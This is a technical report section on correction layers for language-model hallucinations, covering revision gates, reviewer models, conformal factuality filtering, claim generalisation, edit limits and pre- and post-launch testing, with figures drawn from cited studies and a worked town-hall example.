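A rewriter will sometimes produce a bad revision, but the software around it doesn't have to show that revision to the user. It can return to the original text, delete the claim, make it less specific or ask a person. These options prevent some new errors, but they usually lose information or require extra computation.

### Testing a revision before using it

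A cautious system keeps the original answer unless there is good evidence for the new one. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Zhang had 29 freely available models answer questions and then reconsider them without new information. The questions tested reading, school maths and reasoning about cause and effect. Always using the second answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. The table shows the number of changes in four of the combinations.

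| Model and test | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Repairs per new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 381 | 44 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 130 | 44 | 3.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reading | 96 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 122 | 159 | 0.8 |

Zhang uses λ for the harm of a new error relative to the benefit of a repair. If revising has no other downside, always revising is worthwhile as long as λ is below the figure in the last column. Zhang tests only λ = 1.

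Some of the maths runs used a stricter rule, under which the model must reply "KEEP" unless it finds a concrete error in its first answer, in which case it replies "CHANGE" and gives a new one. Under this rule, Olmo 3.1 32B's score rose from 47.5% to 48.6%. It would have scored 26.8% if the software had taken the answer from its second reply, partly because many replies had the wrong format. But the rule can also block every repair, as it did with OLMo 3 7B, which kept all 533 of its right answers but fixed none of its 786 wrong ones.

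Before any revision is made, a gate predicts from the first answer whether revising would help, which avoids unnecessary revisions. Zhang trained small classifiers to make this prediction from features such as the model's confidence and the format of its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Always revise | Revise if the gate allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
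| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, cause and effect | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate worked well for Qwen2.5 7B, but it kept Qwen3-Coder 30B from gaining almost 28 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, because not all of the gates can be traced to separate training and test questions. A gate also can't reject a bad revision, since it acts before the revision exists.

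A separate reviewer can also choose which answers to revise. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Repaired | Broken | Right at the end |
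|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

gpt-oss-20b found fewer errors than Gemini did but led to more repairs, and it rejected only one right answer. Gemini's own reviews would have done more damage if Gemini had followed them. It ignored 15 of its 18 mistaken rejections, and all three answers that it changed became wrong. A rewriter with instructions to fix every flagged claim would probably ignore fewer false alarms. The difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance, but the difference in false rejections is too large for that.

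Before using a finished revision, the system needs to check that the evidence supports the new text and that the original meaning survived. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* cites an editor called EFEC that raised a support score by 12.9 points but preserved the original intent in only 16% of cases. A test of support alone would miss that loss. In 85% to 95% of the correction loops in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, the checker eventually found nothing to refute, sometimes only because the rewriter had weakened the claim.

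*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies both tests in a system that adjusts how difficult a text is to read. A new version replaces the current one only if it stays faithful to the meaning and either reaches the target difficulty or gets closer to it. Otherwise, the system discards it and tries a different kind of edit. A correction layer could apply the same tests, using the number of unsupported claims instead of reading difficulty.

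### Deleting claims with a known risk of error

Deleting a claim is safer than rewriting it if no other claim depends on it. It would be more useful still if the operator knew how often a false claim would remain. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a method for this called conformal factuality, which works as follows:

1. People label every claim in n of the system's answers as true or false.
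2. The software scores each claim for how likely it is to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer each question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim.
3. For each labelled answer, the software finds the highest score of any false claim, or uses 0 if there are none. Deleting every claim up to that score would leave only true ones.
4. The software sorts these n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th score, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and α is the share of answers in which the operator will tolerate a false claim.
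5. In each new answer, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the town hall labels nine answers, and their highest false-claim scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. If the town wants 80% of answers to contain no false claims, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. The table shows what happens to a new answer under three targets.

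| Claim | True? | Score | 70% target (threshold 0.55) | 80% target (threshold 0.70) | 90% target (threshold 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents have 14 days to appeal | Yes | 0.95 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| They can appeal at Mill Street | Yes | 0.85 | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Appealing is free | No | 0.60 | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |
| The office closes on public holidays | Yes | 0.45 | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |

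A 95% target would require a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the software would have to delete everything. The town needs at least 19 labelled answers to avoid this.

The method works because the new answer also has a highest false-claim score, although it is unknown. If the new answer is of the same kind as the nine labelled ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked together. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the threshold removes every false claim from the new answer.

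This reasoning assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the labelled and new answers is equally likely. Random samples from the same traffic meet this condition. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that an update to the AI system can break it, as can an attacker who chooses questions after seeing the labelled examples. The guarantee also depends on the labels. If the town's reviewers label answers using outdated parking rules, the method can only guarantee agreement with those rules.

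Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all questions. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, set one threshold for answers about inventions and landmarks. The overall result met the target, but the filter was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. Adjusting the threshold to each prompt reduced the problem but required several hundred labelled answers per topic. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) instead lets the promised probability vary between prompts, so the filter can keep most of the claims.

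The drawback is lost content. In Mohri and Hashimoto's test on GPT-4's biographies, the filter raised the share with no false claim from under a third to about 80%, but it deleted around half of all claims. The loss can be much greater. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, used 30 labelled answers and a 95% target to filter answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The table shows the results for questions people had typed into a search engine.

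| Out of 100 answers | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim supported | 65 | 15 |
| At least one unsupported claim | 35 | 2 |
| Empty | 0 | 83 |

The method counts an empty answer as a success, so 98% of the filtered answers succeeded by its own measure. The filter kept between 11% and 43% of claims across two models and three sets of questions.

How much damage a correction layer does depends heavily on how well its score separates true claims from false ones. Rehman and Yeh's score measures how similar a claim is to the retrieved passages, so "You have 28 days to appeal" can score high even when the passage says 14. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

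Deleting claims one by one works better for a biography than for an argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a way to filter reasoning by recording which claims depend on which, so that the filter doesn't keep a conclusion after deleting its premises. The method needs a reliable map of those dependencies, which may not exist in practice.

### Making a claim less specific

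Deletion is of little use for short answers, which may contain only one claim. A filter can sometimes remove just the doubtful detail instead, for example by changing "She was born in London" to "She was born in England". Such an edit can't make a true claim false as long as the new statement follows from the original, as it does here.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have a model write a series of increasingly general versions of each doubtful claim and score its confidence in each. The software chooses the most specific version that scores above a threshold, or deletes the claim if none does. To measure what is left, they calculate

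information = 1 − ln(number of people who fit the claim) ÷ ln(number of all people)

The public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore gets an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the first with the second keeps about 70% of the information. In a test with biographies by five models, this method's error rate was on average 21% lower than deletion's when both kept the same amount of information. The method still relies on the models' confidence, so a false claim that a model assigns high confidence to stays in the text.

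Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, compared several policies on 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4. The figures in the table are calculated from the precision they reported.

| Policy | Supported claims shown | Unsupported claims shown |
|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 10,804 | 901 |
| Withhold doubtful answers completely | 7,236 | 129 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,690 | 133 |
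| Generalise doubtful claims, or delete them if necessary | 10,935 | 150 |

Deletion removed 85% of the unsupported claims and only about 1% of the supported ones, a far smaller share of supported claims than was lost in Rehman and Yeh's test. Generalising kept about 260 claims in a vaguer form, and about 15 of those were still unsupported. Withholding whole answers lost a third of the supported claims and removed barely more unsupported claims than deletion did.

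These good results come with a weaker guarantee. Huang and colleagues set their thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 10% of the claims shown would be unsupported. Before filtering, 7.7% of the claims were unsupported, so showing all of them would have met that limit.

Vaguer claims can also be useless. "There is a deadline for appeals" is true, but the resident still doesn't know when to act. The assistant would need to add a link to the rules or the phone number of the appeals office.

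### Limiting what an edit can change

A rewriter that receives the whole answer may change unflagged sentences. *HaloProbe* (2026), a method for correcting image descriptions, marks the objects that its detector classifies as invented. It then prompts the editing model to remove only those objects, add nothing, and change other words only if the grammar requires it.

Models don't always follow such instructions, so enforcing them in ordinary software is safer. Suppose the checker flags only "free of charge" in the answer about parking fines. The software can ask the model for a replacement phrase and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. If the model has to rewrite a longer passage, the software can compare the names, numbers and dates in the two versions, along with words such as "not", "may" and "must", and reject the edit if any have changed outside the flagged phrase.

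For a flagged number, the software can instead require the rewriter to quote the source sentence that contains the replacement number, and a separate checker can then judge whether that sentence is about appeals. Checking only that the number appears in the source isn't enough, because the parking rules also give a deadline for paying.

The size of an edit is easy to measure. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts the tokens changed and the number of separate places where changes occur. Its method changed a median of 32 tokens when correcting C++ programs, compared with 123 when a model was prompted again. A small edit can still do great harm, so limiting edit size can't replace comparing names and numbers.

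Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, limit the number of claims that a system can repair in each round. Their system, TIGER, describes images, audio and video. It lists the facts in the input and in the description separately, so that errors in the description can't affect how it reads the input. It then calculates a risk for each claim:

risk = (1 − support) + w × conflict

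Here w sets how much a contradiction counts compared with missing support. TIGER repairs a fixed share of the claims, starting with the riskiest. Its basic form does this even if every claim is right, so a filter should also require a minimum risk before it edits anything.

Under simplifying assumptions, Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected total risk after T rounds is at most

(1 − αε)ᵀ × initial risk + (β + ξ) ÷ (αε)

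In this formula, α is the share of claims selected for repair, ε the progress made on each, β the side effects on other claims, and ξ the facts lost when the system lists them. Extra rounds shrink only the first term. To lower the second, the system has to cause fewer side effects, lose fewer facts, or make better repairs.

Narrow edits can also leave the text inconsistent, for example by changing an office but not its closing time. The software should therefore recheck any sentence that refers to the edited one and let the rewriter change it if necessary.

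A system that revises in several rounds also needs a rule for what to do if no revision passes. *KG-Guard* (2026) stops after five rounds, the top of the range that Amazon suggests. Returning the latest version at that point isn't safe, since each round may have added errors. Fang and colleagues return the original speech transcript if a correction fails their checks, which cover only the correction's format and whether the model's reasoning is complete. For a minor claim, the filter can show the original with a warning. If the original could cause serious harm, it is better to withhold it and refer the user to a person.

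### Matching the action to the stakes

The best action depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a rewriter fixes a share f of the wrong claims it receives and breaks a share b of the right ones. If a new error does h times as much harm as the error it might remove, editing is better than leaving the claim alone when

chance that the flag is right > bh ÷ (bh + f)

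For the invented filter from the break-even calculation, f is 70% and b is 20%. The chance that a claim is wrong must then be at least 22% to justify correcting it when all errors are equally harmful, 46% if h is 3, and 74% if h is 10. To use this rule, the operator needs a checker with calibrated scores. For example, about 70% of the claims it flags with a score of 70% should be wrong.

The town hall could set its actions as follows:

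| Flagged content | Weak flag | Strong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Library opening hours | Leave the answer unchanged and log the flag | Correct the hours and show the change |
| The deadline for an appeal | Add a warning and quote the rule | Correct it if the rules give the deadline, otherwise ask a member of staff |
| Somebody's private address | Run a more accurate check first | Remove the address and say so |
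| Instructions for making a weapon | Run a more accurate check first | Block the answer |

Goren and colleagues recommend human review in high-stakes settings, but staff can't review everything. The invented filter flags 87.5 of every 1,000 claims by the weaker model. If the assistant makes 10,000 claims a day and each flag takes two minutes to review, the town would need 29 hours of staff time a day. Reviewing only the flags about deadlines, fees and legal rights, a tenth of the total, would take about three hours a day.

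### Testing the layer before and after launch

An operator can test a correction layer on a random sample of real answers without showing the edits to users. People judge each claim before and after correction, without knowing which version is which, and record one of these results:

| Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Repaired |
| Wrong | The same error | Missed or left unchanged |
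| Wrong | A different error | Miscorrected |
| Wrong | Deleted | Removed |
| Right | Right | Preserved |
| Right | Wrong | Broken |
| Right | Deleted or much vaguer | Lost |

A total score would hide most of these differences. In Tanveer's test, gpt-oss-20b's rejections led to 12 repairs and 12 answers that were wrong in a new way. The log should also record technical failures. Under Zhang's "KEEP" rule, Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy fell only from 37.9% to 37.1%, but 664 of its 1,319 replies counted as failed changes.

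The sample must include plenty of error-free answers, because damage can be measured only on right claims. If reviewers find no damage in n independent right claims, they can be about 95% confident that the corruption rate is below 3/n. On the stronger model's answers, the invented filter breaks even only if its corruption rate is below about 0.57%. To show that it meets this limit, the operator would need to check about 530 right claims and find no damage, or more claims if many come from the same answers.

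Reviewers need to check claims the checker accepted as well as those it flagged. The cardiology audit blindly reviewed only 100 accepted claims, so its estimate of missed errors spanned a tenfold range. The operator should set thresholds on one sample and measure the results on another, since a threshold usually performs better on the examples used to choose it.

The operator then has to repeat the test whenever the system changes, even if the operator's own code stays the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a provider may release a new model version, or someone may update the prompts or source documents. When Chen and colleagues set a threshold on claims by GPT-4 and used it to filter another model's answers, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially in maths.

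Setting a new threshold can fix this. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that old thresholds could fail badly after a model was trained further, and that new ones could restore the intended error rate. But the retrained model writes different answers, so people have to label a new sample. Changes in users' questions cause the same problem more gradually. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) explains that after such a change, no method can guarantee the same risk without assuming something about how the old and new cases are related.

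A better model also calls for a new test, because a layer that used to help may make its answers worse.
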